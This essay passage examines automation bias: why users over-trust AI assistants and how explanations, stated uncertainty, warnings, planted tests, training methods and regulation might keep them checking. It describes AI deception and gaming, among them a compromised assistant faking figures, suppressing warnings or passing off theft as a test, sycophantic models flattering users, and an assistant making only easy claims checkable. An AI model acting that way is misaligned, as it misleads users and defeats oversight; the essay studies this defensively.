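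In the rule for when a check is worth making, a good explanation lowers *c*, the effort the check takes. "This tariff suits your usage" doesn't make checking any easier for Graham, but "The standing charge is 41p a day, and page 2 of your last bill shows 53p" lets him check half of the claim in ten seconds.

An assistant could still lie in its explanation. A user can spot a path to the wrong exit of a maze because it has to cross a visible wall, but an assistant describing a tariff can make up the new standing charge. An explanation therefore helps against a compromised assistant only if it leads the user to evidence that the assistant doesn't control, such as the supplier's own price list.

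Even an honest model may be wrong about how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, whether it makes sense to people, and whether it helps them with their task. A readable, persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how the model decided can give users unwarranted confidence. Sun compares highlighted passages, free-text reasons and step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that no single form is enough for every task. For Graham, an explanation is more useful as a guide to what to check than as evidence that the advice is right.

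### Hints instead of answers

Making a check easier won't help people who can't understand what they find. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the design of an assistant affects how much its users learn. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part. During maths practice, some used an ordinary chat interface based on GPT-4, some used a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

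When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chat got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues think the ordinary-chat students used it as a crutch. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most of them asked for the answer, and that the chat's answers were right only 51 per cent of the time.

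The hints may not account for all of the benefit, because the tutor also included material from teachers, which could have made it more accurate. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, so students who copied from it would at least copy correct working. They might still learn less, though, since the developers who learned Trio with an AI also did worse on the quiz if they relied on it instead of thinking for themselves.

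Students keep what they learn from a tutor even if the tutor is later compromised. This makes hints attractive for a 20-year-old who has never read an electricity bill. But hints take longer than answers, and Graham, who could read bills before he got an assistant, would probably switch them off. The experiment tested whether students could solve problems, and nobody has shown that students taught with hints are better at catching an AI's mistakes.

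### Answers that admit doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied whether people check more when an AI's answers express uncertainty. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, and half of those answers were wrong. Some answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" for one group, and with impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" for another. Everyone could search the internet.

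People with no AI got 74 per cent of the questions right. Those who saw only confident answers from an AI that was wrong half the time got 64 per cent. Adding "I'm not sure" to some answers raised this to 73 per cent, which mostly undid the harm. Impersonal expressions of doubt raised it to 68 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The expressions of doubt added no noticeable time on average.

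Within the "I'm not sure" group, expressions of doubt raised people's accuracy from 44 to 52 per cent when the AI was wrong and lowered it only from 92 to 89 per cent when the AI was right. People said they had searched the internet for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of those that didn't. The main drawback for a developer is that this group was less willing to use the system again.

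The exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

If people respond so strongly to a few words about a model's certainty, a model that used those words accurately would help them a lot, and developers could try to train models to do this. But a compromised assistant could discourage people from checking just by saying it was certain.

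Kim and colleagues' figures show no sign that users learned to relax when the assistant didn't express doubt, which would have done extra damage. When a wrong answer sounded confident, people who had seen "I'm not sure" on other answers were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent both for people who had seen impersonal doubts and for people who had seen none. But eight questions may be too few for anyone to learn to trust an answer because it comes without doubts, and a year of using an assistant for bills would be a better test.

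An app can also show uncertainty as numbers or colours. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight medical questions. The app showed either no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red background behind uncertain words. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources, such as the web links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

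People may treat a detailed display of doubt as a substitute for checking. If three words in an answer are red, they may assume the rest is correct. An app can calculate the colours from the probability that the model gave each word, which makes them harder to fake than a sentence like "I am certain". But those probabilities measure how predictable each word was, and a false statement can consist entirely of predictable words.

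### Warnings, and why people stop reading them

The easiest design to add is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested such notices in three experiments in 2026, using their made-up tissue samples and a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. People saw the warning once, before they started. In the first experiment, they read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, they read only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

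| Average errors on the samples the AI got wrong | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | AI switched off, warned | AI switched off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (175 people) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Second experiment (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third experiment (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Warnings appeared to work in the first two experiments, but the third, which repeated the second with more people, showed almost no benefit while the AI was on. Even people who had read the warning made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people who worked without any AI, who got only 4 per cent wrong. The warning may have done more to stop people from learning the AI's mistake, but in the third experiment the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant after the AI was switched off either.

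The first experiment also had a group who read that 80 per cent of the recommendations were right, which is the same fact framed positively. With the AI on, they made errors 20 per cent of the time, between the rates of the other two groups. Ignorance of the AI's error rate doesn't explain why people followed it. Those given no figure followed it most, even though they guessed on average that it was wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 per cent.

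In the first experiment, people who read warnings did just as well on samples where the AI was right, so the warnings did no visible harm. But the task was easy, and anyone could see the right answer by looking.

People can forget a warning they see only once, so most chatbots display one all the time. But people become habituated to a signal that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong, and they respond to it less and less. If one in 200 of Graham's bill summaries is wrong and all of them carry a warning, 199 out of 200 warnings are false alarms. Ignoring them is both easy and sensible, because a warning on every summary doesn't help him decide which one to check.

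No experiment here tracked for months how people responded to a chatbot's disclaimer. In related studies, Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often after seeing 50 permission requests, and putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to Skitka's students.

A warning that appears only when something looks wrong would be more informative for Graham. Suppose an app flags 50 of his 1,000 summaries, including four of the five that are wrong. A flagged summary then has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the others. He has good reason to read the 50, and each mistake he finds encourages him to keep reading flagged summaries. The nudges that Qazi's group tested on physicians were similarly meant to direct their scrutiny to where a model is less reliable.

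Selective warnings are easier to sabotage than a permanent notice built into the app. The notice still appears if the assistant is compromised, but people stop reading it. If the assistant decides when to show a warning, an attacker can switch the warning off when it is needed. Warnings should therefore come from a separate source, such as the bank or a second model from another company. Even then they may not be enough, since most people in Li's experiment missed the attack even when an alert interrupted them.

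### Errors avoided, good advice lost and time spent

Different experiments used different tasks, so their percentages are hard to compare. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo and colleagues tested several designs side by side. They asked 397 people in the US to answer questions from a law school admission test on their own, then showed them advice from GPT-4o, half of it wrong, and let them change their answers. One design added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words to show the model's uncertainty, and a third gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. The study's figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

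| Design | Took good advice | Refused bad advice | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66% | 44% | the baseline |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | about the same |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | longer |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | longest |

The simple reminder worked best. It led people to reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. But it didn't clearly improve their judgement on a second task, estimating quantities, and Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. People also found all three designs less helpful than a plain answer. Everyone had to answer alone first, so even the plain version included a form of cognitive forcing.

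Today's assistants are wrong much less than half the time, which changes the balance between errors avoided and good advice lost. Suppose an assistant disagrees with its user on 1,000 questions and is wrong on 50 of them, and people behave as they did in this experiment. Highlighting doubtful words would save the user from following 9 pieces of bad advice but make them reject 133 more pieces of good advice. Leaving out the answer would prevent about as many errors and lose 76 pieces of good advice.

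These figures are rough. The drops in how often people took good advice were not statistically significant, and people would probably reject less advice from a better assistant. Taken at face value, though, the figures mean that highlighting is worthwhile only if following bad advice does about 15 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, and leaving out the answer only if it does about 8 times as much. Most of Graham's bills don't meet that standard, but paying £5,000 to the wrong account easily does, as does taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner.

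This is a good reason to use the more demanding designs only where a mistake would be expensive. If the app made Graham wait 30 seconds and say what he expected to pay before each of his 1,000 payments a year, the checks would take more than eight hours, and he would soon type any number that let him continue. If his bank's app did this only for the 20 largest payments, the checks would take ten minutes a year, and he might still think about his answers because the question would be rare. A compromised assistant also could not switch off the checks, since they would be in the bank's app.

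## Can training, drills and rules keep people checking?

A bank's app can make Graham pause before a large payment, but it can't make him check the payment carefully. Airlines, airports and regulators have tried to get people to check properly through training, practice, planted tests and legal duties.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and mostly followed its wrong instructions anyway. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether seeing a machine fail first helps. In the experiment, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students trained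 with an aid that gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, while the aid worked perfectly for the rest.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced them. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of all the students followed it, with little difference between the two groups. Experiencing missed alarms had reduced errors of omission but not errors of commission.

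A companion experiment from the same laboratory used wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Students who had seen these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they watched the system no more closely while the aid was silent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21 per cent of the experiment's participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

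Each group had roughly a dozen people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the two experiments found the same pattern from opposite directions, which makes it more believable that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. This is a sensible response, but it makes courses harder to design. A drill in which Graham's assistant recommends a bad tariff would probably make him read its tariff advice more carefully, but it probably wouldn't help him notice that the assistant had forgotten his repeat prescription.

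More checking would not prevent every error. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong, but most had not checked properly. On earlier faults they had checked an average of 49 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 per cent for the students who caught the mistake.

### A chatbot exercise for medical students

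*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes an exercise that let 185 second-year medical students see how a chatbot affected their judgement. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, each student ranked the possible diagnoses for a written case, consulted the chatbot, and ranked them again.

Accuracy rose overall, most among the students who started out weakest. It improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students seem to have known that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change made them more accurate.

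The exercise used one case, had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, and included no later test, so it doesn't show that the students became any less likely to follow bad advice. Its designers recommend a discussion with teachers afterwards. This may be the most useful part, because students who learn that they gave up the right diagnosis because of the chatbot have experienced a failure themselves instead of only hearing about one.

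### Having to explain a decision

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check more when they expect to have to justify their actions. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. This benefit was broader than the one Bahner's students got from experiencing failures, but it depended on what participants were accountable for. An employer who holds staff accountable only for how much they produce shouldn't expect it.

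Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing it on pilots in a flight simulator made no significant difference, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. Perhaps airline pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can't add much. The link between feeling accountable and checking may not be causal, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

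Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tried a version with no experimenter in the room. Forty people played a game in which they shared resources with an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, but not on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game didn't test whether anyone caught a machine's mistakes, so it provides little evidence about checking.

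Graham doesn't have to explain his electricity bills to anyone, but he could ask his sister to pick five payments every few months and have him explain them, which would take perhaps half an hour. Accountability is easier to arrange in a workplace, but it is also easier to abuse. A manager who gives someone 300 AI-written documents a day to approve, then blames them for the one that was wrong, doesn't make the work any safer.

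### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport security officers search thousands of bags for weapons that are almost never there. People get worse at spotting things that rarely appear, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The software usually adds a fake item to 1 to 4 per cent of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the officer examines the same bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The system also alerts officers when they miss a fake item and records the share each officer finds. At many European airports, officers who score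 below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

Buser and colleagues checked whether these scores reflect the ability to find real weapons. They analysed about 1.2 million fake items shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. Officers whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But the scores overstated how well officers detected real items, since officers found a larger share of the fake ones.

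This is good evidence that planted tests can measure vigilance, but there is less evidence that they improve it. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the officers may just have learned to recognise the images. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that comes closer to showing improvement. Newly trained officers searched several sets of images, and threats were rare in all but one. The officers found threats more reliably in that set, and the improvement carried over to the next one, when threats were rare again. Neither study compared airports with and without planted images.

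Officers can sometimes spot a fake because it looks wrong. They rated 34 per cent of one sample of images as having visible flaws or showing something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to make only a small difference to detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that if the software always lined up the fake items properly with the rest of the luggage, officers would miss 12.8 per cent of them instead of 11.7 per cent.

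### Could an assistant carry planted errors?

*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* proposes a similar system for hospitals, with fictional patients among the real ones. Software could occasionally change the amount or recipient of a payment awaiting Graham's approval. Whether he approved or rejected the altered payment, the software would block it, tell him it was a test, and show him the real one.

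One objection is that these tests involve lying to users, some of whom will act on the lie. That would be decisive if a developer ran the tests secretly. It is much weaker if Graham agreed to them in January, chose how often they happen, can stop them at any time, and learns the truth within seconds. Airport officers also know that they will see fake weapons, but not when they will appear.

Planted errors can harm even users who have consented to them. If the test were a false statement about blood thinners, Graham might read it, close the app and take the ibuprofen before the correction appeared. He might also remember the false statement and forget the correction. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making an AI's mistake after they no longer had its help. Planted errors therefore suit actions that software can hold back, such as payments and outgoing emails, but not advice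 that a user can act on alone.

Even then, the blocking could sometimes fail. Suppose Graham approves 1,000 payments a year, five of which are wrong, and 25 planted errors would raise the share of mistakes he catches from 20 to 60 per cent. He would then catch three of the five real mistakes instead of one. If a planted error that gets past the block does as much harm as a real one, the tests are worthwhile only if fewer than two of the 25, or 8 per cent, get past it. If the assistant made only one real mistake a year, the limit would fall to 1.6 per cent.

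So as assistants improve, tests become harder to justify by accidental errors alone, but they would still help against an attacker. On the same invented figures, tests would raise Graham's chance of catching a single fraudulent payment from 20 to 60 per cent, provided they looked something like the fraud.

The assistant shouldn't run the tests itself. If it were compromised, it could stop them or pass off a real attempted theft as a test. Suppose Graham notices a payment to a stranger and rejects it, and the assistant congratulates him on passing a test. He would think he had done well and report nothing. His bank would be a better choice, because it can block a payment and confirm independently whether it was a test.

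Airports already separate these roles to some extent. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes the company's more than 20 years of supporting the UK's regulated programme as an outside contractor. But a programme also needs someone to use the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that American airports had not been sending complete results to the national database, so the government was less able to use them to improve training.

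Employers have more to gain from planted tests than households do. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 fake items to distinguish strong officers from weak ones with even modest reliability, and more if the result would affect someone's job. At 25 tests a year, Graham would wait four years for a usable score. A company testing 200 staff at the same rate would have 5,000 results in one year, enough to tell whether its accounts department catches half of all bad payments or a tenth.

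### Practice without the machine

Someone who checks must also be able to recognise a mistake. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automated flight systems does not reinforce pilots' manual flying skills. It encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued similar advice the same year. Neither document set a minimum number of hours of manual flying.

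The FAA based its warning partly on flight data that showed an increase in manual handling errors. The data support its view of the problem but don't show that more hand flying would solve it. If the mental skills of flying fade faster than handling does, as Casner's simulator study suggests, pilots would probably benefit more from navigating without the map display than from just holding the controls.

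Graham could do the equivalent by reading one bill a month before he looks at the assistant's summary, then comparing the two. At five minutes a bill, this would take an hour a year. He would catch few mistakes this way, but the practice would help him keep the skill to spot one when he checks an important payment.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to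 people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness is a weak standard. The students who had only heard that Bahner's aid could fail knew the risk, but 80 per cent of them overlooked the first fault it missed. A slide about automation bias might make hospital staff aware of it without changing how they read scans. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch, but a provider could use planted tests to show that its design works.

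Most consumer assistants fall outside Article 14 because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. Software that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan is high-risk, but a general assistant that pays electricity bills usually isn't. An assistant sold specifically to manage patients' medicines might count as a medical device, and Article 14 could then apply. Graham has no duties under Article 26 either way, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

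### How long the effects last

Bahner's students trained with the aid and took the test on the same day, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted a month. Even within the test, the difference between the groups had mostly disappeared by the time the aid missed a second fault. The fault was overlooked by 22 per cent of the students who had only heard about failures and 18 per cent of the others. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one missed fault as the others had from the training. That is reassuring if the first failure does little harm and is easy to notice, but not if it leads someone to pay £5,000 to a fraudster.

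The evidence on the other measures doesn't show how long their effects last either. Wilkins notes that nobody knows this for accountability. The airport figures cover four years, but the tests with fake weapons continued throughout, so the figures don't show what would happen if the tests stopped. Until someone follows people for months after a single course, it is safer to assume that the effect fades and that drills need repeating. A planted test every two weeks would also reveal when Graham had stopped checking, which a course he took in January could not.

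## How could assistants be trained not to encourage deference?

Courses and planted tests are meant to change what Graham does. Developers can also change the assistant by training it to give answers that are easier to check and less tempting to accept unread. But the usual way of training assistants may reward answers that are harder to check and more tempting to accept unread.

### From ratings to behaviour

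A language model first learns to predict text. Developers have traditionally used people's ratings to turn it into an assistant. People compare answers to the same question and say which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores new answers by how much it predicts people will like them. The assistant then answers many questions, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on other material, such as examples based on a written description of how the model should behave, but that human feedback is still central.

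None of these steps measures what happens after an answer is rated. A rater judging advice about blood thinners doesn't take the tablets, so a wrong answer that sounds right can score well. The rater also can't know whether the user will still be opening bills in six months.

Training can turn a slight preference into a nearly universal one. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that confidently tells Graham what to do, and 40 per cent prefer one that shows him how to check. A standard preference model turns this into a difference in score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a common form of training, the odds that the assistant gives the confident answer are then multiplied by

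*e*^(difference in score / *β*),

where a smaller *β* lets the assistant move further from its original behaviour. If both kinds of answer were equally common at first and *β* is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 58, and the assistant gives the confident answer 98 per cent of the time. Four raters in ten wanted the other kind, but users would hardly ever see it.

The 60 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends on which answers people actually reward. If most raters preferred answers they could check, the same arithmetic would make those answers nearly universal instead.

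### What users give a thumbs-up

Sharma and colleagues looked at this in the conversations that Claude's users had chosen to rate. They picked out those with "disempowerment potential", which could distort the user's beliefs or in which the user handed the AI a value judgement or a decision that depended on their values. The last two are close to deference, but the paper distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Children rightly defer to their parents, for example, and deference disempowers someone only if it leaves them with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their values.

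Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. In the rarer conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened, ratings apparently depended on whether users noticed it. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgements, and often regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

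But a rating covers a whole conversation, so someone may have rated a conversation highly for its useful parts even though it also misled them. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case training on them would partly give people what they want.

### An indifferent preference model

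A preference model is built from more than raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested one directly. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering reply, for instance by asking it what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

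In the test, the preference model picked the reply it rated highest from a growing number of replies. If it tended to rate disempowering replies lower, it should have picked them less often as the number grew. Suppose 30 per cent of replies are disempowering. A preference model that always avoided them when it could would pick a disempowering reply from a set of eight only if all eight were disempowering, which happens less than once in 10,000 times. The real preference model picked them at roughly the same rate however many replies it had to choose from.

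The preference model didn't push the assistant towards disempowering replies or away from them. That is better than the thumbs-up data might have suggested, but a developer who wants fewer such replies will have to specifically reward avoiding them. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke problematic replies, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The judge was also unreliable. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, or treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

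### Agreement and trust

An assistant that goes along with its users may also encourage them to defer to it, because flattery may make people trust the flatterer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, after measuring how often models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. In one example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

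In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. Compared with people whose model disapproved of what they had done, those whose model approved

- rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale;
- were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship;
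- rated the answers about 9 per cent higher for quality;
- trusted the model 8 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

In another of the experiments, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who were told an AI had. But the label made no difference to how much the reply swayed their judgement, so knowing that flattery comes from a machine doesn't seem to help people resist it much.

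The comparison is somewhat artificial. According to an earlier version of Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told the disapproving model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people's preference for the other model is unsurprising. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so the model that condemned every user was probably wrong about many of them. The researchers didn't include a neutral model because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiment shows that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but not how they would rate a fair-minded reply that mentioned the other person's side.

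It also measured trust after one conversation about one subject. If Graham's assistant tells him he was right to be cross with his nephew, he might then read his bills less carefully, but the experiments didn't test whether trust carries over from one subject to another. Some of it probably would, though this is a guess.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that discourage training assistants for approval alone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that AI could foster "complacency and dependence". The constitution accepts dependence if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is.

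That is close to calibrated reliance. By December, Graham's assistant would fail the second condition no matter how good its advice was, because his trust no longer depended on its performance. This is hard for an assistant to detect when it sees one bill at a time, but an app could detect it by recording how long he looks at each summary.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of the document's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to deference, which criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", thereby "risking paternalism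 or worse". Under the Spec, the model should instead consider what the user might think on reflection. The Spec gives the example of someone about to send an angry email: "When appropriate, GPT can surface these considerations and help the user reflect." The model may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

For Graham, this would mean pointing out that a cheap tariff has a large exit fee, then switching him if he still wants it. The two documents overlap, but the Spec's passage is about whether the user is choosing what he wants, while the constitution's is about whether his trust is deserved. A user can be choosing what he wants even though his trust is undeserved. Graham has thought about it and does want a cheaper tariff, but he is relying on a false figure.

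Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The phrase "when appropriate" does leave a lot undecided. Models also don't always behave as their developers say they should. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

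### One question, two answers

It helps to see what a developer would be training for. Suppose Graham asks whether to renew his home insurance or take a quote from another company. The assistant could reply:

> The new quote is clearly the better choice. I've read both policies closely and weighed everything that matters for a house like yours. Switching will save you £53 a year without leaving you worse covered. Shall I arrange it?

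Or it could reply:

> I recommend the new quote. It costs £312 a year, £53 less than the £365 in your renewal letter. Both policies have a £250 excess and cover flooding and subsidence (see page 3 of each). Shall I arrange it?

In both 44-word answers, the assistant makes the same recommendation, promises the same saving and offers to do the work, without a warning or a lecture. The only support the first gives Graham is the assistant's account of its own diligence, which might not be true. With the second, he can check in ten seconds whether the renewal letter shows £365. He probably won't do this every time, but having the option takes him no extra time.

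Some definitions of a good answer would not distinguish these two. In the preference model experiment, a reply could count as not disempowering if it refused, asked for consent or sent the user back to their own values. That is sensible if Graham asks whether to forgive his nephew, but if he asks about insurance, an invitation to explore what security means to him would be maddening. A judge looking for those features might mark both answers as equally bossy.

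### Waiting to see how the advice turned out

Developers could train assistants on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction, and have assistants check in with users from time to time. Sharma and colleagues propose both as future work and report no trial of either. The low ratings from users who regretted what they had done are a small reason for optimism, because they suggest people judge better once they know the result.

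But Graham often won't know the result. If the assistant asks in March whether he is happy with his tariff, and he hasn't compared it with anything, he will say yes. An assistant trained on such answers could learn to keep him happy in March as well as in January. Training on his actual bills would be better, though that could reward a tariff that is cheap for the twelve months the developer measures and expensive afterwards. The developer would also probably have replaced the model that gave the advice by the time a year's results came in.

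A quicker approach is to improve the raters' judgement by giving them the renewal letter and both policies and asking them to read all three before rating the answer. This should catch many mistakes that the assistant states confidently, but it costs far more per rating, and a rater with 20 pages to read may skim.

Even if all this worked, it would mainly improve the advice, which would give Graham more reason to stop checking it. To discourage habitual deference, a developer would also have to reward something else, such as users' ability to tell when the assistant is wrong.

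### Confidence that means something

One way to help users tell is to train the assistant to say how likely it is to be right. The developer asks it questions with known answers and has it state a probability *p* with each reply. It loses (1 − *p*)² if the reply is right and *p*² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is *q*, its average loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Overstating its confidence costs it points on average, and so does false modesty.

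An assistant can be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which answers to check. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 980 right, with all 20 mistakes among 100 hard ones. If it reports 98 per cent confidence every time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Reporting 100 per cent for the easy questions and 80 per cent for the hard ones would show users which answers to check, but it would cut the average squared error only from 0.0196 to 0.016. A developer who wants the assistant to make this distinction may need to reward it more strongly, for instance by giving hard questions extra weight.

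Training on approval may discourage assistants from admitting uncertainty, since people were less willing to go back to a system that said "I'm not sure". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026, so it at least wants its models to acknowledge their limits. The scoring method works only where somebody knows the right answer, so it suits questions about doses and standing charges but not the question of what Graham owes his sister.

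### Rewarding answers that people can check

A more direct method would reward answers that help people judge whether to accept them, as the second insurance answer does. The developer would collect equal numbers of correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and give each to a person who has the relevant documents and two minutes to decide whether to accept it. The assistant would earn a reward when people accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. A way of answering that persuaded everyone whether or not the answer was correct would earn little, because half of the answers people accepted would be wrong.

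I don't know of a trial that has done this with household advice, but explanations that were quick to check reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, which suggests that it could work. It would also be expensive, so developers would be tempted to replace the person with a second model. But an answer that a model can check in a second may still take Graham half an hour to check.

An assistant could most obviously game the reward by making the easy claims checkable and leaving out the awkward one. In the second insurance answer, both prices and the pages on flooding and subsidence could be right, but the answer could omit that the new policy excludes Graham's garage. Graham would check four things, find them all correct, and be more confident than if he had checked nothing. To prevent this, someone other than the assistant would have to list the facts that could change the decision, and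 the reward would have to depend on whether the answer covered them.

### Tests of support for users' agency

Developers need to measure such behaviour before they can reward it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon, Samuelson, Haimes and Anthis, measures how often assistants support people's agency through six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the users' questions and grade the replies. Support was low to moderate overall and varied widely. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, which is a reason to distrust any single score for "agency".

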